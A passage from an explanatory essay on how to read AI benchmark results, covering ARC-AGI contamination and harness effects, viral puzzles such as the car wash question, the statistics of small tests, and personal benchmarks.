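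According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the tasks need no language or factual knowledge. They assume only ideas that children typically have before age four, such as what an object is, simple arithmetic, and the difference between inside and outside. People wrote every task and gave each a different logic, so remembering the solution to one doesn't solve another. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but uses harder rules, often several at once. People take about five minutes per task, compared with half a minute in the first version.

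ARC Prize bases official scores on unpublished tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models and 120 fully private ones for the competition, where programs run without internet access. The semi-private tasks could leak through the companies that receive them.

Models now get close to perfect scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

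### Signs of familiarity with the format

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. ARC's displays use the same colours for these numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours, so the model must have learned the colour scheme in training.

The colour names show that the model recognised the ARC format from the numbers alone. Hundreds of ARC tasks have been public since 2019, so a model trained on the web almost certainly saw them. Having recognised the format, the model could draw on whatever else it had learned about ARC tasks, such as which kinds of rule are common. The names don't show that it had seen the task it was solving, and knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't help find the rule.

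ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the training data for o3-preview, an earlier experimental model, included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, presumably from the public tasks. In December 2024, o3-preview scored 76% on the semi-private tasks, and 88% with more computing power. The o3 that OpenAI later released was not directly trained on ARC tasks and scored 53% at its medium setting. The training data may explain some of the difference, but the released o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat and using less computing power per question.

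Chollet and Knoop's team calls the wider problem knowledge overfitting. Ordinary overfitting leads to a low score on a private test, but with knowledge overfitting a model can still score well, because the private tasks are so similar to the public ones that training on enough tasks of the same type prepares it for them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company could train a model this way. The model writes new tasks and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most tasks in the private test would be of a familiar kind, so the model would have a method for solving them without having any of the answers.

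Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with both versions, but can't tell whether companies did it deliberately. They also say they "cannot precisely quantify the magnitude" of the effect.

A tester could roughly estimate how much the models depend on the format by presenting the same tasks in an unfamiliar notation, such as random letters for the colours. A tester could also roughly estimate how much the models depend on practice by using new kinds of rule that people find no harder than the old ones.

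### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 handmade games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

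To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared programs that solve them. They considered the games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This method compares ARC's games only with each other, and it is harder to check whether a game resembles an existing video game.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less than it did in the earlier versions, and scores on the public and private games can't be compared. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* attributes this gap to the difference in difficulty.

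### Counting moves

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many moves it needs. For each completed level,

level score = (h ÷ a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the model made. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The ratio h ÷ a can't count for more than 1.15, so one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result. Thinking and running code don't count as moves.

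Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 21. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero. A model that completes only the first level of every six-level game, as efficiently as people do, scores 1/21, or 4.8%. Because efficiency is squared, the model scores only 1.2% if it needs twice as many moves. For the same reason, a model that cuts its moves by 30% while completing the same levels roughly doubles its score.

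To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level. The model loses little on that level, since finishing it in so many moves would earn at most 4%, but it also loses the chance to play the later levels, which are worth more. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, based on the 4% limit alone.

### How people can solve every game and average 48%

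Almost 500 members of the public tested the games, with about ten people trying each one for the first time. The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's number, but one lucky run could then set an unreasonable standard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The change to the median in April 2026, along with a higher cap on level scores, raised scores by about half a percentage point.

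ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people independently completed every level of each game. This doesn't mean that a typical person can do so. On the public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players completed the game r11l, but only two of 14 completed bp35. A game that only one person in ten can beat would still have about a 26% chance of meeting the two-person standard if ten people played it.

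OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded plays that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. This score includes partial credit for games that people didn't finish and deductions for extra moves.

An invented example shows how the two claims can both be true. Ten people try a level, and five complete it, in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 moves. The baseline is 20 moves. The two players who used the fewest moves reach the cap and score 132% each, the third scores 100%, and the other two score 44% and 25%. The five who failed score zero, so the average is 43%, even though people can solve the level.

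A model that scores 100% plays about as well as a typical successful player, which is much better than the average tester. People might do better if they tried for longer. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes. Completing a game earned them only an extra five dollars. OpenAI's 48% applies to the public games, so it can't serve as a baseline for scores on the private ones.

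### The May 2026 diagnosis

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. If every game had six levels, a model would score 0.43% by completing only the first level of one game in every eleven, as efficiently as people do.

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tried to explain these scores using 160 recorded runs on the public games. The team wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three kinds of failure.

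The most common failure was to identify what a move did without working out how it fitted into the game. In cd82, Opus identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to rotate the container and then pour to copy a target pattern.

The models also mistook the new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Sokoban and Frogger. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. It then wasted moves on actions that make sense only in Breakout. The model was applying a known method to a game where that method didn't work. It wasn't recalling a solution, because the new games had none to recall.

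A model could complete a level without understanding why its actions worked. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves by acting on a false belief that clicking teleported its character. The error didn't prevent it from finishing that level, but the next one required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept the same belief and got stuck.

ARC Prize concluded that Opus settled too quickly on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker than it looks, because the model did not return its reasoning in the normal test. The team instead used a separate "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe its thinking, so the explanation for its 0.43% score comes from different games and a different setup than the score itself.

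### What the harness discarded

In July, OpenAI looked into why its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing so badly, and found two problems in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most the last 42 pictures.

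At launch, ARC's prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model could therefore keep a plan by writing it in its visible reply. But the prompt had no warning that anything left in the model's private reasoning would be lost. OpenAI says its models normally keep that reasoning, both in training and in its products.

OpenAI changed the harness to preserve the model's reasoning and to use compaction, which replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past level 1 on the official leaderboard.

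The score almost tripled, but the model may not have completed more levels. The score squares efficiency, so completing the same levels with 41% fewer moves would have had about the same effect. OpenAI also didn't report separate results for the two changes, and it had an obvious interest in showing that its model could do better than its official score. The explanation is still convincing, because a player who keeps forgetting their own thinking should do badly at a game they have to learn by playing.

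### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and passes on only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
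|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking in its visible replies when it couldn't reason privately, and the harness preserved those. The adapter also seems to do more than preserve private reasoning. With effort set to "none" (the bottom row), it raised the score by more than 60 points, although the model presumably had no private reasoning to preserve. Better access to earlier moves, or to summaries of them, could explain this gain.

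Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness, while Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software. With ARC's Standard harness, which is common to all models, Astra scored 62.7%, more than a third below its best. But the best semi-private score in that harness had been below 1% in May, and small changes made to the harness between the two results are unlikely to explain such a rise. According to ARC Prize, the adapter contains no strategy for the games and gives the model better access to its own earlier work.

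Astra had less memory in the Standard harness, so it invented a compact notation for each game. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the next steps of its plan. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms.

The score does not reflect cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

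### The results at the end of 2026

In October and November, four more models scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize results page. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists scores by harness from the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

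(The results page lists Claude's 97.7% without naming the harness. Its figures for the other two models match their adapter scores, so this is presumably an adapter score too.)

The choice of harness changes which model scores highest. Claude leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 leads in the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to 100% that they now hardly separate the models, but scores in the Standard harness are still well below 100%.

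Such high scores on unpublished games are strong evidence that the models aren't recalling solutions, but weaker evidence that they aren't applying methods learned in training. The public games have been available since March, and a company could have had a model generate thousands of similar games and trained on them, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier tests. The private games were designed to make such practice less useful, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much it contributed to the scores. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

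### The case for each harness

ARC Prize originally wanted a plain harness because a carefully designed one can contain much of the solution. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness can also help less obviously, for example by including hints about what to try first. If every model gets the same prompt and no tools, the designers' ingenuity can't raise one model's score above another's. ARC Prize compares this setup to a person walking into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

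The foundation also cites an experiment with a harness from Duke University researchers, who had worked with three of the public games. The experiment tested it on two other games. On a variant of tr87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that specially designed harnesses don't carry over to new games, but the tr87 result shows that one can work very well on a game its designers hadn't used. The harness's main feature let the model search its record of past moves with code. In hindsight, the improvement on tr87 was an early sign that memory was a large part of the problem.

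The comparison with a person is also weaker than it seems, because a human tester remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. To match the original harness, they would have to forget their thoughts after each move and rely on their notes. Using the same harness for every model is not necessarily neutral either. ARC Prize changed its prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original one differently from the others. Models trained to keep their plans in private reasoning will also lose more in the Standard harness than models that write their plans in the reply.

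The adapter score shows what customers can expect from a model with its normal settings, but it is harder to compare between companies. Each company stores and summarises the conversation in its own way, so a higher score could come from better summaries. Outsiders also can't read the preserved reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems right. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can learn a new game, and the Standard score shows how well it does so when it has to keep its own notes. Similarly, a change in Starburst's procedure made its later scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

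Unlike these two harnesses, the systems in ARC Prize's competition are designed for these particular games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, built on an openly available Qwen model. It stores confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable programs in files, so it can consult them after the original conversation is gone. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which, despite its name, doesn't use the 25 public games. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design and training, so the score is weak evidence of what the Qwen model could do by itself. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard.

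### How much of the May diagnosis survives

The memory problems could have caused much of what ARC Prize described in May. The most doubtful finding is that GPT-5.5 couldn't settle on a theory. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it noticed the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A model that has to interpret the game from scratch on every move would probably do the same, however well it reasons.

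The failure to learn from one level to the next is also hard to interpret. Opus identified the mirrored movement in ar25 by move 4 and found another mechanism on move 227. If its harness had the limit that OpenAI describes, the early moves were gone from its context long before move 227. Like the token limit in the Tower of Hanoi study, the harness could have caused a failure that looked like a lack of ability.

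Opus's mistakes in ka59 and cd82 are harder to blame on memory. A model that forgets should be more likely to drop a theory than to keep it, and in ka59 Opus kept a wrong one. Its notes may have kept the theory but not the weak evidence for it, though, which would have made the mistake harder to notice. In cd82, Opus needed to combine two effects that it had seen only two moves apart, so both were still in view.

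The models did make false analogies, and better memory wouldn't stop a model from mistaking a new game for Breakout at first. But comparing a new game with a known one can be useful. Knowing Sokoban, for example, should help with a game that involves pushing boxes. The weakness is failing to drop the comparison once the game behaves differently, and a model may need to remember its failed predictions to recognize that it should drop it.

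The May analysis also didn't clearly separate poor note-taking from poor understanding. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness, so a model can do well there if it writes down what it will need. Earlier models evidently didn't do this well enough. To find out how much of their failure was due to poor notes, a tester could rerun GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the same public games with their reasoning and earlier moves preserved. If GPT-5.5 still played ls20 as if it were Breakout after thirty moves, lost memory would not explain the mistake.

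## Single puzzles and small tests shared by users

Most people who test models have one puzzle and a chat window, rather than 55 private games and two harnesses. In July 2026, posts described a crossword grid with no clues, whose entries were the names of 150 Pokémon, the creatures in a Japanese series of games. OpenAI's newest model at the time filled it in correctly, then timed out on a grid with 1,025 names. *OpenAI's newest model just solved a crossword with zero clues* (Tom's Guide, 2026) called the success "a huge deal for the future of AI".

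The model can recall the names, since lists of Pokémon are all over the web. Unless someone had already published the solved grid, it has to work out where the names go from the lengths of the entries and the letters where they cross. If the grid used the original 150 Pokémon, a three-letter entry must be Muk, the only name that short. A four-letter entry could be Abra, Jynx, Onix or Seel. If a crossing name shows that it ends in X, only Jynx and Onix are left, and one more crossing letter tells you which one it is.

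So the model probably didn't recall the solution. But filling in forced entries, guessing where necessary and going back after a contradiction is a known method, and a short program can carry it out. The posts leave out the model's reasoning setting and how many tries it took. They also leave out whether it could run code, so readers can't tell whether it kept track of 150 crossing names itself or wrote a program that did. The timeout is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have been nearly finished or far from a solution.

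### What a few tries can establish

If a model solves a puzzle on its only try, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. By convention, the interval leaves out rates that would make this result less than 2.5% likely, and with a single try, the chance of success is the success rate itself. More tries narrow the range, though slowly at first.

| Tries, all successful | True success rates that fit |
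|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5–100% |
| 3 | 29–100% |
| 5 | 48–100% |
| 10 | 69–100% |
| 20 | 83–100% |
| 100 | 96–100% |

These ranges apply only to the same puzzle under the same settings. A hundred tries at one crossword would give very little evidence of how well the model does on other crosswords.

Comparing models takes more tries than people expect. Suppose one model solves a puzzle in four of five tries and another in one of five. If the two were equally good, the five successes would be spread at random over the ten tries. Of the 252 ways to spread them, 52 give a split at least as uneven as four to one. The p-value is 52/252, or about 0.21, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five tries each, only scores of 5–0, 5–1 and 4–0 fall below that threshold.

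A model's result on a single puzzle can change when the test is repeated, even if its overall accuracy barely moves. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set riddles, ciphers and other puzzles for one another. It tested nine models on 255 of them and ran two of the models twice. On the more than 200 puzzles whose prompts were identical in both runs, each model's overall accuracy moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. But 9 to 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and about as many changed from wrong to right, so roughly one verdict in ten flipped. This happened even though the test software had set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness.

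### One chess game against each model

A game of chess gives more information than a single answer because the model has to make dozens of moves. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes one person's games against the leading models of spring 2025, usually one per model. The author, who is rated 2100 on the website Lichess, above the 90th percentile, recorded how well each model played and when it first hallucinated, for instance by inventing a move.

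Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 completed their games without hallucinating, but lost. DeepSeek's R1 also avoided hallucinating, though only because it was checkmated early. Grok 3 lasted four moves. The author thought o4-mini played best. Its moves were close to perfect and it had the better position until it hallucinated after 15 moves.

The comparison favours o4-mini because published openings help most in the first 15 moves. Pleiss and colleagues found that models play far better in well-known openings than elsewhere. Claude and o3 also played the later part of the game, which o4-mini never reached, so their average quality of play covers harder positions. One game is also weak evidence of reliability. A model with a 3% chance of hallucinating on each move will play 30 moves without hallucinating 40% of the time, so one of two equally reliable models could easily hallucinate during a game while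 the other does not.

The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. o3 and o4-mini-high had played "catastrophically" in some earlier casual games, and the author suspects this was because the prompt had asked them to play "blindfolded". The models also kept track of the board differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the whole game on every move, while o3 tried to use a Python chess library, failed, and had to reconstruct the position each time. One commenter recalled that the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo could play very long games with almost no invented moves. Someone suggested in reply that the software in that case had asked the model for another move after every illegal one.

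### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although he needed to take the car with him to wash it. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

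Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models, then put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 said "drive" on the first try. When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right.

The models were right in 106 of these 530 tries, or 20%, almost the same as in the first round. One try per model had therefore given a good estimate of the average, but it was a poor guide to particular models. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first try and wrong on all ten later ones, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten. Sonar's one correct answer would get full credit from a grader who only checks for the word "drive", but it relied on a strange argument, that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

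Wunderlich also gave 10,000 people the same choice of two answers through an online survey platform. 71.5% chose "drive", which is lower than most people who laughed at the chatbots would have guessed. Some of the others probably clicked without reading carefully, so the figure may reflect attention more than common sense. Still, the human baseline is much larger than in most puzzle tests.

The text around the question can change the result completely. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short reasoning framework called STAR. With only the framework in the prompt, the model answered "drive" in 20 of 20 tries, and then in another 100 of 100. When the framework was placed inside two versions of a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model passed six of 20 tries with one version and none of 20 with the other. The six passes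 are ambiguous, because only two of those answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Another five answers mentioned this but didn't pass. A program scored the answers by looking for certain phrases, so it may have scored a few incorrectly.

Results also depend on whether a model's thinking mode is on. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, collected 89 single tries from ordinary chat apps between March and May. Every GPT model in the May batch failed in ChatGPT with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay likewise says the failures come mostly from small models or models with thinking off.

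One exception was DeepSeek's R1, which in April reached the right answer in its written thinking, then labelled the question a riddle and switched to "walk", much as other models treated the altered riddles from Princeton as trick questions. In May it got the answer right. Horrocks credits an update to the model, which is possible, but a model that is right half the time would fail the first try and pass the second in a quarter of such pairs. Horrocks also concludes that Mistral's new default model was worse than the old one, because the old one was right in two of three modes and the new one in none, but that difference has a p-value of 0.4.

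### Why "drive" can also be the wrong answer

A model may answer "drive" because it defaults to driving as the safer answer, without accounting for the need to have the car there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a second question, in which the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Walking makes sense in that case, so a model that always favours driving gets it wrong.

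They wrote 100 pairs of this kind on everyday subjects. The two versions in each pair differ by about one word, such as "couch" changed to "lamp", and people had to agree that the change reversed the sensible answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more demanding option in every try where it was necessary, but also in 18% of tries where it wasn't. GPT-5.4 chose it in 92% and 31% of tries, respectively. Human raters chose it 96% and 10% of the time, but these figures make them look more accurate than they are, because the researchers had used the same ratings to select the pairs. Opus ranked first of ten models when scored only on the questions with a hidden requirement, but fourth when scored on both versions.

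Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with public weights. They measured how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive", both for the car wash and for an ordinary trip to a coffee shop. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, because the car must be there. But the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, though it was weaker for the car wash. Six models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

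The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance. But it favoured walking only slightly even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small influence was enough to change its answer to "drive". In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write a reason, the same model was right once in ten tries.

These pairs are a better test than repeating the original question, which shows how often a model says "drive". Adding the gift card version shows whether the answer depends on the need for the car. The pairs also change how some remedies are judged. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a broader set of questions with hidden requirements, but it didn't make the model any better at distinguishing the two versions of a pair.

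### How failures get selected

If 1,000 people try a question that a model gets right 99% of the time, about ten will see it fail. Those ten have something funny to post, unlike the other 990. Someone who knows the model only from such posts may conclude that it always fails. Selection works in the other direction for hard puzzles. If a model solves a hard puzzle in only 1% of tries, about ten people in 1,000 will see an impressive success.

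A failure that goes viral can still be typical. Reruns of the car wash question showed that most models of early 2026 got it wrong most of the time. The original four screenshots couldn't have shown this, because nobody knew how many other questions people had tried that week without finding anything worth posting.

Testers also choose the puzzle. Two weeks after the Pokémon story, Hawking (2026) gave several models a cryptic crossword and reported in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find* that people "eat the machines for breakfast" at it. Each cryptic clue combines a definition with wordplay, and the solver has to work out where one ends and the other begins. The two stories are compatible because the puzzles have little in common except the grid. Sharma and colleagues also found cryptic clues hard for models. Of the 17 puzzles that none of the nine models solved, three had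 that tag.

Researchers sometimes deliberately select questions that models get wrong. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. They used a program that rewrote questions when a strong model answered them correctly, and kept versions that caused failures. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 54.8% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues say the set is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

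### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit about models' elementary mistakes, worked out which abilities the questions needed, and wrote new questions. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. In one, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front that have no steam rising from them.

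The top five of 18 models answered correctly in 96–98% of single tries. They got at least one of the four right in every family, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Most of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If mistakes fall at random, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If the models had always failed on a few types of question and been perfect on the rest, their mistakes would have clustered, and the score for all four would have stayed close to 97%. The results look more like occasional slips. Such slips still matter to someone who plans to use a model thousands of times without checking its answers, and the stricter score makes them easier to see.

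A first question got into the test only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had failed it in at least one of four tries. It also had to be simple, relatable and high in "shock value", the researchers' term for how absurd a leading model's failure looks. This is a sensible way to find embarrassing weaknesses, but a score of 97% on these questions doesn't imply that the model gets 3% of ordinary easy questions wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

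### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is an older, similar test with trick questions and everyday reasoning about space, time and people. According to Epoch AI, it has 213 questions with six answer choices each, and each model is tested five times. Its human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions.

When SimpleBench came out, the best model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%, and Claude Fable then reached 81.9%. The SimpleBench website has now crossed out its claim that people outperform every tested model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its heading, presumably because a newer model has passed the human baseline.

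It is hard to know when models caught up with people, because the human average of 83.7% comes from only nine people, and another nine might have averaged several points higher or lower. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of ten points (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%. Gemini's 76.4% would already have been inside it. Exactly when a model passed 83.7% therefore matters very little.

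### Timeouts and answer keys

The person who posts a puzzle usually also grades it, and has to decide how to count an unfinished attempt, like the one on the larger Pokémon grid. Sharma and colleagues found that this choice can affect even a careful comparison. They stopped each answer after ten minutes and calculated each model's accuracy only on the puzzles it had finished. Models tend to time out on the puzzles that are hardest for them, so leaving those out raises the scores of slow models. After the researchers reran some of the missing puzzles, Grok 4.7's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 50.6% and Kimi K3's from 65.0% to 62.9%.

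Counting every unfinished puzzle as wrong has the opposite fault, because the score then partly measures speed. In the final results, Kimi K3 scored 60.7% on the puzzles it finished, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.0%. But Kimi had no usable result on 26 puzzles, while GPT-5.6 Sol had results on all of them. If all 26 count as wrong, Kimi's score falls to about 54.5%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's. A post can avoid the problem by reporting the number of unfinished tries separately.

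The answer key can also be wrong. On Puzzling Stack Exchange, people hide solutions in "spoiler" blocks, and Sharma and colleagues initially used the first block of the accepted answer as the key. In one puzzle, that block mentioned an intermediate step, letters in a Bacon cipher, and the solution, TRON, came three blocks later. A check of 50 puzzles found that this method had produced five wrong keys. The researchers then had a model extract the final answer from the full text, which changed the scores by up to 2.8 points.

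Which model graded the answers made less difference. None of the nine scores varied by more than 1.6 points across three leading models used as judges. A simple text comparison recognised only 45–60% of the answers that the main judge accepted as correct. For a single riddle, the most useful precaution is probably to write down which answers will count as correct before asking the model.

### To publish a puzzle or hide it

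A puzzle must be shared for other people to rerun it, but once it is online it can enter the training data of later models. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says that the viral examples no longer work because "It's been learned." Yet in a later poll by Opper, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still wrongly chose walking. The more widely a question spreads, the less a correct answer shows about reasoning, because nobody can tell whether a newer model reasons better or was trained on discussion of the question.

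Some puzzles that users treat as private tests have already been discussed publicly. *New Personal AI benchmarks* reports that Claude Fable 5 immediately solved its author's favourite private test question, a hard version of a puzzle about prisoners and a light bulb. The post links to a January 2020 web page about the puzzle. Fable may well have worked out the solution, but its success is weak evidence that it did.

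When a puzzle is kept secret, as with Epoch AI's game, readers have to trust that the rules were clear and the answer correct. Some methods combine some of the benefits of secrecy and publication. Humanity's First Exam released about a fifth of its questions. Li and colleagues recorded a hash of their questions, a short code calculated from the text, before testing any model on them. Changing even one letter gives a different code, so anyone who later has the questions can confirm that they are the original ones. A hobbyist could post a puzzle's hash along with the result and publish the puzzle after finishing with it.

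Testers can also compare a model's results on old puzzles with its results on puzzles posted after its training data ended, if they can keep finding new ones. Sharma and colleagues compared puzzles from 2020 or earlier with 56 posted after 1 May 2026, by which time the training data of six of their nine models had ended. All nine did worse on the new puzzles, by 6 to 24 points. However, Grok 4.7 had the largest drop, though its training data may run to June 2026 and so could include some of the new puzzles. Some of the new puzzles may also be harder, and with only 56, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

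### Faults that formal tests share

Researchers, like hobbyists, often report scores without error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the source of the validity checks in the opening section, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. About 27% included questions chosen because they were easy to get. When a benchmark defined the ability it was meant to measure, experts disagreed about the definition almost half the time.

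A formal test usually has a written procedure and more questions than a screenshot, so other people can find its faults and sometimes correct them. But a thousand questions don't help if they measure the wrong thing, and a small test with a clear purpose can be more informative to the person who made it.

### The case for personal tests

A personal test can match what its owner uses models for. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang points out that popular coding tests draw on programming contests, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which are only a small part of what people want from a model. As an alternative, he describes nearly 100 tests that Nicholas Carlini took from his own conversations with models. Most run the model's code and check the result, so Carlini doesn't have to judge each answer by eye.

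ezyang adds a task to his own collection only if a leading model has failed it. This keeps the tests from being too easy, but it makes new models look better than they are. Suppose the old model solves each of 100 tasks 80% of the time. It will fail about 20 of them on a given day, and those 20 become the test. The old model's record on them is 0 out of 20. A new model with exactly the same ability will solve about 16. To make a fair comparison, the owner has to run the old model again as well, and it will probably also solve about 16.

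Privacy is another advantage. Someone can test a model on their own notes or code without publishing them, which keeps the answers off the web. As with Starburst, though, the company that runs the model receives the material, unless the user runs the model on their own computer.

Personal tests also make people read transcripts, where they notice things that a score leaves out. In the chess games, the author made a typing error in the final move against o3, and the model pointed out that the move was illegal. R1 missed the same kind of error. These are single incidents, but they suggest testing properly whether models catch such errors. *New Personal AI benchmarks* calls for more problems that show something beyond a score, and describes the light bulb puzzle as disappointing because Fable solved it without revealing anything about how it thought. One replacement it proposes is to have a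 model teach the tester an unfamiliar subject and see how much the tester learns. The post admits this would be hard to score, but the tester would at least find out whether the model is a good teacher for them.

### What a useful post should report

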